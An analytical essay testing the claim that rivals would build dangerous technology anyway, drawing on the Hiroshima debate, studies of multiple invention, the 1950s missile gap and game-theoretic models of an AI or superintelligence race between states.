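# "If we don't build it, someone else will": testing the claim with the methods and evidence of counterfactual history

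## The claim and the events it is tested on

"If we don't build it, someone else will" is a common defence of work on dangerous technology. Physicists used it for nuclear weapons, and the heads of leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies use it now. It rests on the replaceability claim that if one actor does not build a technology, another will. Nobody can directly observe whether this is true, because the people who make the claim usually build the technology. Historians have argued for eighty years over a claim with the same difficulty, that the United States needed to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki to end its war with Japan. Their methods and findings are useful for judging the replaceability claim.

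In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, in which Altman also raised the idea of a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American project that built the atomic bomb. By the end of that year the two men had helped to found OpenAI.

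Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, put the claim more compactly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Anthropic uses the same reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its AI model to have. It calls its own existence a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

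People also make the claim about work they have already done, saying that someone else would have done it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, discussed regret in an interview with Jany Hejuan Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two", so he did not feel very guilty. He thought Newton and Einstein were different, because without them the delay might have been decades.

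These statements concern actors of very different sizes. Hinton was speaking about one person, Altman about one company, and Amodei about companies and then countries. The version about countries is widespread. In 2025, TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* reported that even people who think AI could threaten human survival tend to believe an American slowdown would let China pull ahead.

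An actor's size matters because it changes the lag, the time a follower (an actor behind) takes to reach a capability after the leader (the actor furthest ahead) does. Hinton's lag is a week or two, and Amodei's lag for a single company is also short. But the same essay implies that governments could stretch the lag for autocracies to years. Amodei wants to deny these states chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building more carefully. Even if the claim seems obvious for a researcher or a company, it therefore needs more support for a country, since very few countries could take the place of the United States, while thousands of researchers could take the place of one researcher.

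### Five statements in one

Whatever the size of the actor, the claim contains five separate statements about a rival.

1. Ability: the rival can build the technology, or soon could.
2. Intention: the rival means to build it and would go through with it.
3. Timing: the rival would finish about as soon as the leader would have.
4. Quality: the rival's version would be no better for the world than the leader's, and perhaps worse.
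5. Independence: the leader's stopping would not change the rival's plans.

Amodei's essay covers four of these in a few lines: the recipe for powerful AI is "incredibly simple" (ability), its economic and military value is enormous (intention), others would be nearly as fast (timing), and no existing enforcement mechanism could persuade autocracies to stop (independence). Anthropic's bet depends on quality, which is also why Altman minded the prospect of Google arriving first.

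The statements can fail separately, with different results. If no rival has both the ability and the intention to build the technology, it stays unbuilt when the leader stops. If a rival has both but is slow, stopping delays the technology, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with it. If the rival's version would be safer, the leader does harm by finishing first. If the rival's effort depends on the leader's, stopping could slow the rival or speed it up. A rival that was working only to keep up might ease off, while one that had given up hope of winning might work faster.

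Most proposals to slow AI depend on independence, which is easy to leave unstated. Unilateral restraint means stopping or slowing without an agreement that rivals will do the same. A conditional pause also begins alone, but ends if others do not join. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a version in which a company resumes training if its halt doesn't influence anyone else. The builders' position has shifted. In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026), and Amodei argued for one at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He still applies the claim to a country acting alone. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz 2026) reports that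 in December he supported a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

All five statements have to be true of the same rival, so the combination can be much less likely than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Having several rivals raises the probability that someone else would step in, because one is enough. If there are three, each with a 33 percent chance, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one would step in is about 70 percent. In practice, their outcomes are far from independent, because competitors in one field buy the same equipment, read the same papers and watch the same leader, so whatever stops one of them may well stop the others.

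### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something in the past, or in the expected future, had been different. Most can be put as "if A had happened, B would have happened". *Counterfactual reasoning (philosophical aspects)* sets out the standard terms. A is the antecedent, the change the speaker supposes, and B is the consequent, the result the speaker thinks would follow.

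*Counterfactuals* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a match that was never struck. The striking is the antecedent and the lighting is the consequent. But the sentence is true only under unstated conditions, such as the match being dry, the wind being light and the room containing oxygen. If we add to the antecedent that the room had no oxygen, the sentence becomes false. We also can't keep every real fact except the striking, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Someone has to choose which facts to hold fixed, and Goodman found no way to state that choice without relying on other counterfactuals.

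Anyone who judges the replaceability claim has to choose which background facts to hold fixed when supposing that the leader does not build. The rival's engineers presumably stay where they are, but its money may not if investors or ministers supplied it out of fear of the leader. The rival goes on building if we assume the money stays, but it may stop if we assume the money goes. To assume that the rival acts independently of the leader is in effect to assume that certain background facts would stay the same if the leader did not build. Historians have worked out rules for making such assumptions with some discipline.

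Another of the encyclopedia's examples is closer to the builders' words. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot the president. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. It would be true if a second gunman had been in place and ready to fire. The replaceability claim is a sentence of the second kind, so the fact that a technology exists doesn't support it. The support has to come from evidence of a rival with the means, a plan and a date for building the technology.

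### How the claim resembles the argument over Hiroshima

The claim that the bombs were needed has the form "without X, there is no Y", where X is the atomic bombing and Y is Japan's prompt surrender. The replaceability claim has the opposite form, "without X, there is still Y", where X is the leader's work and Y is the arrival of the technology. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows both patterns. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window while Billy ties his shoes. The window would not have broken without Suzy's throw, but it would still have broken if Billy had not tied his shoes. If Billy had instead been holding a rock, ready to throw if Suzy did not, Suzy would have been replaceable, even though her rock would still have been the one that broke the glass.

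The builder makes the same kind of claim as the historian who thinks the atomic bombs were unnecessary, because both say that the result would have come anyway. The critic who tells a company that its stopping would make a difference argues like the historian who thinks the bombs were needed. A standard of proof that is fair in one argument ought to be fair in the other. A person who demands documents before believing that Japan would have surrendered anyway should want comparable evidence before believing that a rival laboratory would have built the same thing.

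In both arguments the consequent also needs a date. The historian J. Samuel Walker surveyed the research on Hiroshima in 2005, and *Hiroshima at 60* in The Wilson Quarterly summarises his conclusions. Walker judged that Japan would probably have surrendered fairly soon without the bomb, before any American invasion, but that the United States needed the bomb to end the war as early as possible. These judgements are consistent because "Japan surrenders by mid-August" and "Japan surrenders by the end of October" are different consequents. "Someone else will build it" is likewise incomplete unless the speaker says by when.

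An outcome is inevitable if it would still have happened after many different changes to earlier events, and contingent if small changes would have prevented it. Amodei has written that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. Even if he is right, the date could still vary by decades. Similarly, few historians doubt that Japan would have lost the war without the atomic bombs, but they disagree about when the fighting would have stopped and how much death and destruction would have come first.

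### From fission to the first Soviet bomb

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find that neutrons break uranium into lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explain the result as nuclear fission. |
| October 1939 | President Franklin Roosevelt receives a letter from Albert Einstein warning of powerful new bombs and of German interest in uranium, and sets up a committee to study the matter. |
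| August 1942 | The US Army creates the Manhattan Engineer District to build an atomic bomb. The effort becomes known as the Manhattan Project. |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany's surrender takes effect. |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic device in the Trinity test, in New Mexico. |
| 26 July 1945 | The United States, Britain and China issue the Potsdam Proclamation, which demands the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatens "prompt and utter destruction". |
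| 6 August 1945 | An American aircraft drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. |
| 8 August 1945 | The Soviet Union, neutral towards Japan until then, declares war. |
| 9 August 1945 | Soviet troops invade Japanese-held Manchuria. Hours later an American aircraft drops a second bomb, on Nagasaki. |
| 10 August 1945 | Japan offers to accept the Potsdam terms provided that the emperor keeps his prerogatives as sovereign. |
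| 11 August 1945 | The United States replies that the emperor's authority will be subject to the Allied commander. |
| 14 August 1945 | Emperor Hirohito decides in favour of accepting, and Japan notifies the Allies. |
| 15 August 1945 | Japanese radio broadcasts the emperor's announcement. The formal signing follows on 2 September. |
| 1 November 1945 | Planned date for the American invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands. The surrender made it unnecessary. |
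| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan. |

Three intervals in this list matter for the argument. Germany, the rival whose possible bomb had prompted the American effort, surrendered ten weeks before Trinity, and the work went on. The planned invasion of Japan was twelve weeks after Nagasaki, and most of the dispute over whether Japan would have surrendered anyway is about what could have happened in that time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and six weeks after Trinity, but by then the United States had built the bomb, shown that it worked and lost some of its secrets to spies. The replaceability claim depends on how long the Soviet Union would have taken if none of this had happened, which the dates of actual events can't show.

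### The historians

Writers on the bombings fall into two main camps, with many people in between. Traditionalists hold that the bombs were needed to end the war promptly and that they spared the United States a bloody invasion. Henry Stimson, secretary of war in 1945, set out this view in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that he estimated a million American casualties in an invasion. Later traditionalists include Robert Maddox and Robert Newman. Revisionists hold that the bombs were not needed. Early on, they could cite the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (the Survey), a government study of what the air war had achieved. It concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry or an invasion. The best-known revisionist is Gar Alperovitz, whose *Atomic Diplomacy* appeared in 1965. Walker and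 Barton Bernstein, who are in the middle, accept that Japan had not decided to surrender before Hiroshima, but think it quite possible that the war would have ended before November without the bombs.

The camps also disagree about why the United States used the bomb, which is easily confused with whether it needed to. Walker's earlier survey, *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, describes how the historian Herbert Feis separated the two questions. Feis wrote in 1961 that the bomb was not needed to force a surrender within a few months, but that using it was justified because American leaders were trying to end the war as soon as they could and expected to save lives. Alperovitz agreed that the bomb was not needed, but thought the motive was mainly to impress the Soviet Union. Only the question of need is counterfactual. The question of motive is about what actually happened, so diaries and letters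 bear on it directly, though Walker found that President Harry Truman's are inconclusive and sometimes contradict each other.

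## The case that someone else will build it

### Szilard and Einstein in 1939

The physicists who first made this argument about nuclear weapons had a particular rival in mind. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worked with Albert Einstein in Germany, visited him on Long Island. According to EBSCO's *Albert Einstein's Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, Szilard wanted to persuade Einstein that a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from each splitting atom split more atoms, was feasible, and that someone had to alert the American government quickly. Einstein first wrote to the Belgian ambassador, whom he knew, without success. He then signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted.

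In that letter Einstein (1939) gave Roosevelt two pieces of evidence about Germany: it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin research institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. The Berlin scientists could repeat them because physicists in both countries published in journals anyone could read, and fission was a German discovery. So Americans could not keep Germany from the physics by declining to study it.

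Being second could be fatal. Einstein warned that a single bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port and some of the land around it. At the time, physicists thought a chain reaction would need several tons of material, probably too much for an aircraft to carry. Seven months after his warning, according to the encyclopedia article *Einstein–Szilard letter*, scientists in Britain estimated that it would need less than ten kilograms.

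Szilard and Einstein only had to show that Germany might build a bomb. Their evidence didn't show that it would, or even that anyone could. The possibility was enough because doing the research when Germany wasn't would waste some money, but leaving it to Germany might give Hitler the only atomic bombs in the world. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that would have justified some spending, and the first instalment was only $6,000, which Roosevelt provided for the physicists' research after the economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

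This is an argument for taking a precaution, and it weakens as the precaution itself becomes more demanding and dangerous. The United States began a full industrial effort on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and taking the precaution now meant creating the weapon that Szilard and Einstein feared. *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (Hypertextbook, 1997) notes that Einstein later called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life. But he and Szilard had a stronger case than later builders in one respect. The United States had no bomb project in August 1939, so whatever Germany was doing could not have been a reaction to one.

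### How often people discover the same thing separately

Szilard could name a rival, an institute in Berlin, but someone who can't name one can still appeal to the fact that several people often reach the same result independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876, only hours before Elisha Gray reached the same office. Brian Potter (2025) recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in 1922, and that the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961.

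In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) took these cases to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his bolder hypothesis from two years earlier that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. The legal scholar Mark Lemley applies the same idea to technology. He writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant inventions show that separate teams came up with almost every one at about the same time.

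Merton thought other people would eventually have made even a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to do what one genius did. On this view, Hinton was right to treat Newton and Einstein as different from himself only in how long the world would have waited for others to do their work.

Lists of cases can't show how common independent discovery is, because nobody compiling them counts the discoveries that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that do estimate a rate. Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 63 percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when a survey reaches them, the chance over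 a whole project is about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publishing, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that separate teams were working on the same protein for 2.9 percent of proteins. Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013 the US patent office held proceedings to settle who had invented something first, and its 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 amount to about 0.02 percent of successful applications.

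Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. Suppose that each year there is a probability *p* that someone else publishes it. The probability that nobody has done so after 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 67 percent if *p* is 2 percent and 54 percent if *p* is 3 percent. So if a scientist dropped the idea for a typical paper, probably nobody else would publish it within two decades, which is surprising given cases like Bell and Gray.

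But the typical paper is not very important, and important problems attract more researchers. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy supposes that *p* might be 10 percent for an important idea, which lowers the probability that nobody finds it in 20 years to 12 percent. Potter's own study of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 also suggests that more than one person often pursues an important idea. For 105 of the inventions (55 percent), more than one person had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For 72 (38 percent), more than one had succeeded or come close.

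### From discoveries to large projects

The builders of AI and nuclear weapons can fairly conclude from this that others will have the same idea if it is visibly important. The figures are much weaker evidence about whether another organisation would carry out a huge engineering project, and how soon.

Even at Clancy's rate of 10 percent a year, the chance that someone repeats the work within five years is only 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). A rival would be more likely than not to finish within a year only if the annual chance, *p*, exceeded 50 percent, well above any rate in Clancy's review.

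In 33 of Potter's 105 cases, others had described the invention or worked on it, but nobody else came close to making it work. For example, several groups tried to make ammonia using high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. Potter's sample is also limited because he started from a list of inventions that exist. It leaves out any technology that several countries could have built but none did, however common such technologies are.

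Some apparent replacements also depended on the person they would have replaced. Thomas Hancock developed a way of vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Potter tried to leave out such cases but admits he can't always identify them. But counts of duplicates also miss some people who would have stepped in. Clancy points out that once somebody announces a discovery, the people most capable of making it independently hear the news and work on something else.

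Merton saw the main difficulty in applying his idea to a project with few possible builders. He wrote that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If too few people work on a problem, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was warning governments against funding only one or two groups per problem, but his point applies even more strongly to a bomb that only a few states could afford to attempt.

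Secrecy may reduce the number further. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when scientists on each side largely lost access to the other's journals. The share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85 percent, and the subjects they worked on became less similar each year. So rivals seem to duplicate each other's work partly because they read each other's papers, and a leader who stops publishing might be harder to replace than one who stops building but keeps publishing.

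### Amodei's reasons for not stopping

AI today fits Merton's conditions for inevitability better than most technologies. A great many capable people are working on the same problem with similar tools, and they know how valuable success would be. Dario Amodei starts from the premise that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, but his argument for taking part includes more than the claim that others would do it anyway.

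In his September 2026 essay Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Rivals who would build AI regardless would presumably continue even if Anthropic stopped, so Amodei does not treat their persistence as a sufficient reason to build.

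The rest of his case is that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their systems, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, a careful company can lower the total risk below what it would be without that company. It can publish safety methods that others adopt, and it can make good practices a competitive advantage, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

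This mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require Anthropic to finish first. But Amodei's evidence for how large the effect is comes mostly from his own experience and his reading of the company's record. He also acknowledges that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that such a company "also accelerates the field". Total risk falls only if the improvement in everyone's safety practices outweighs the time lost to that acceleration.

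His argument therefore works only if other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices and move faster when it is ahead, but would carry on if it stopped. All of that could be true, since a company may adopt a popular testing policy to win recruits and still refuse to give up its main product. But it means Amodei can't treat rivals' plans as fixed. He has to claim that a halt would influence them less than a good example would.

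Two of his colleagues have added to the case in testimony to Congress. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2025 that AI from authoritarian nations would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders personally wanted. This is a claim about the quality of the rival's version, but mainly about whom it would serve. Whether its makers could control it is a separate question, and democratic governments can't guarantee that either.

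In December, Chhabra (2025), also speaking for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If so, China's ability to replace the United States depends partly on American decisions, as Amodei's proposal to deny chips to autocracies implies.

### The race as government policy

American officials apply the argument to the whole country. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers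 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), quotes both documents and argues against them.

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, President Trump replied that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed and argued that the United States could lose even if China doesn't reach superintelligence first. China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users downloaded one Chinese family, Qwen, three billion times in six months. According to Leavy, rules that discouraged American companies from releasing such models would leave the developing world building on Chinese ones.

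Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all the others.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing too, or is likely to.

They then model the choice facing two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 points instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

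In this form the argument is stronger than the replaceability claim, because racing is the better choice whether or not the rival would have built AGI. But it depends on the scores. If racing while the rival held back carried a large enough risk of catastrophe, its value could fall below 3, and the leader would then do better to hold back too. The argument also treats the rival's choice as fixed while the leader makes its own, so it assumes the two choices are independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute both the scores and the assumption of independence.

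The table below applies the five parts of the replaceability claim to each version. A part is "asserted" if the version's holders state it or offer evidence for it in the passages discussed here, and "assumed" if their conclusion relies on it but they don't say so.

| Version | Ability | Intention | Timing | Quality | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard and Einstein, 1939 | Asserted, from the work in Berlin | Asserted as a possibility, from the halt in uranium sales | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed, with no American project to react to |
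| Independent discovery | Asserted | Assumed, since others must keep working on the problem | Asserted for famous cases, but rates vary widely | Assumed | Asserted where the work really was separate |
| Amodei, autumn 2026 | Asserted | Assumed | Assumed | Asserted | Assumed for a halt, but denied for safety practices and pace |
| US government, 2024 and 2025 | Assumed | Assumed in the word "race" | Assumed | Asserted, as a matter of national interest | Assumed |

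## The case that racing creates the race

The replaceability claim takes the rival's plans as given. Critics of racing reply that builders often misjudge those plans, and that acting on the misjudgement can make it come true. If the rival has no serious programme, the claim fails on intention. If the rival then starts one because the leader did, the claim also fails on independence, and the leader has helped to create the competitor it cited as its reason for building.

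Haydn Belfield, who has studied existential risk at the University of Cambridge, draws this argument from two American cases in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Physicists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but in June 1942 Germany decided against an all-out effort. In the late 1950s experts pressed for a rapid build-up of long-range missiles because they wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. Belfield calls both efforts sprints and argues that the United States needed neither to deter its rival, and that both sped up the development of weapons that endangered everyone. The atomic bomb project also produced secrets that helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

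Belfield accepts that some sprints are justified. He thinks the physicists were right to advocate one in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. He advises finding out whether a rival is sprinting before joining in. The missile case shows how difficult that can be, even in peacetime with several intelligence agencies working on the question.

### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By the end of the year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. The United States planned to have 65 in 1961.

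The agencies had used the number 500 before, in 1956, when they predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have 500 long-range bombers. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then noticed that the tail numbers on Soviet bombers ended only in the digits 0 to 4, which suggested that the factory made them in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the episode. He writes that after Sputnik, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

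In February 1960 the agencies approved a more careful estimate of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have ready. Bird and Bird set it beside the numbers that analysts worked out later:

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

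The joint estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review, explains that analysts had good evidence of Soviet missile tests but hardly any of production or deployment. Since they could not see most of the country, they decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none. They later concluded that in 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs while they developed better ones. The first model was enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long.

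Several people and organisations had reasons to encourage the error. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers, and its estimates were usually the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, made much lower estimates from the same evidence. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington was a leading critic of President Eisenhower's defence policy and hoped to succeed him.

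Better information ended the scare. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, called the missile gap a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

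Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In his 2017 memoir, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quotes, he recalled believing that Americans "were again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". He remembered the 1961 estimate as "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The September estimate was higher, but four matches the later count. To Ellsberg, the number was also evidence about Soviet intentions. For a few years the Soviet Union might have been able to build enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it had not tried. That cast doubt on the assumption behind his work, that Soviet leaders wanted world conquest as Hitler had. He came to regard his part in the build-up as the greatest mistake of his life.

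By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, kept building them after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than a thousand by 1967.

The Soviet force grew too. An American estimate published by the U.S. State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 a year later. The timing is consistent with the American build-up provoking the Soviet one, but doesn't prove it. In 1958 the Soviet Union had decided to wait for better missiles, and by early 1961 it was flight-testing them. Penkovsky warned that year that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. At least some of the growth would therefore have happened without the American build-up.

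The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence of a reaction. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. The next year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within range of American cities. Historians commonly give his shortage of ICBMs as one of the reasons. If they are right, the American lead helped prompt a dangerous shortcut, even if it did not start the Soviet missile programme.

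The missile gap is therefore strong evidence that a country can race against an imaginary lead, and weaker evidence that doing so makes the rival race. It doesn't show that either country would have gone without ICBMs, since both were developing them before Sputnik. The scare mainly affected how many the United States built and how fast. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival, as when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, earlier than most American officials expected.

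### Why a race to superintelligence might defeat its purpose

Three recent papers apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant what supporters of a race believe, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

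For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, its ability to retaliate after an attack. A well-informed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. The leader could avoid an attack if the rival did not understand the danger, but then the rival would not be racing. The leader could also try to hide the project, but its size would make that hard. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Preventing the rival from stealing the technology would preserve the leader's advantage but give the rival more reason to attack.

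A country that led the race and avoided war would still have to control its AI system. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a country a decisive advantage only if the technology improved very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, so an American project meant to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

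This argument should trouble anyone who accepts its two assumptions. It doesn't apply to people who want a lead in AI for other reasons, such as Leavy, who worries about which country's models the developing world will use. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the scores in the prisoner's dilemma that seems to favour racing. They first lower the value of both countries racing, because haste raises the risk of several kinds of catastrophe. For example, if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. They then lower the value of racing alone, because a rival that can steal or copy AI models may never fall far enough behind to be dominated. Finally, they raise the value of mutual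 restraint, because countries that cooperate could also reduce the danger of war and work together on safety.

The last column below, calculated from their scores, shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before a country does better by holding back too.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing is always better |
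| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing is never worse |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33 percent |

In the last row, a country whose rival holds back with probability *p* can expect 5*p* points from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above one third. Katzke and Futerman use scores of 10, 2, 1 and 0, which lower the threshold to one ninth. Game theorists call this kind of game a trust dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint but wants to race if the other does.

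Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that only the order of the scores matters much. Before they add the gains from cooperation, that order makes racing at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does, so much of their case depends on whether countries could actually cooperate. They also set aside the possibility that a race between the two countries would be worse than domination by the rival, for instance because it could cause human extinction. If a race would be worse, the last row would favour holding back even against a rival that was certain to race.

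Without that assumption, they take no position on what to do about a rival that will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because one country's choice affects the other's. They warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since it gives the rival a reason to fear falling behind and may persuade it that mutual restraint is hopeless.

How much this matters depends on what China is doing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, they argued, researchers still moved between countries, and companies released many leading models openly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly concludes that China was not obviously speaking or acting as though it meant to reach superintelligence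 first. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying and, like the Air Force and Lanphier, gain from a frightening estimate of the rival.

This evidence concerns what China says and does in public, so it can't rule out a secret programme. The analysts of the missile gap wrongly treated missing evidence as a sign of hidden missiles, but missing evidence doesn't prove restraint either. Satellites can photograph large data centres, as they once photographed launch sites, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. A country may also pretend to be further ahead than it is, as Khrushchev did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that advances in AI are relatively easy to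 fake.

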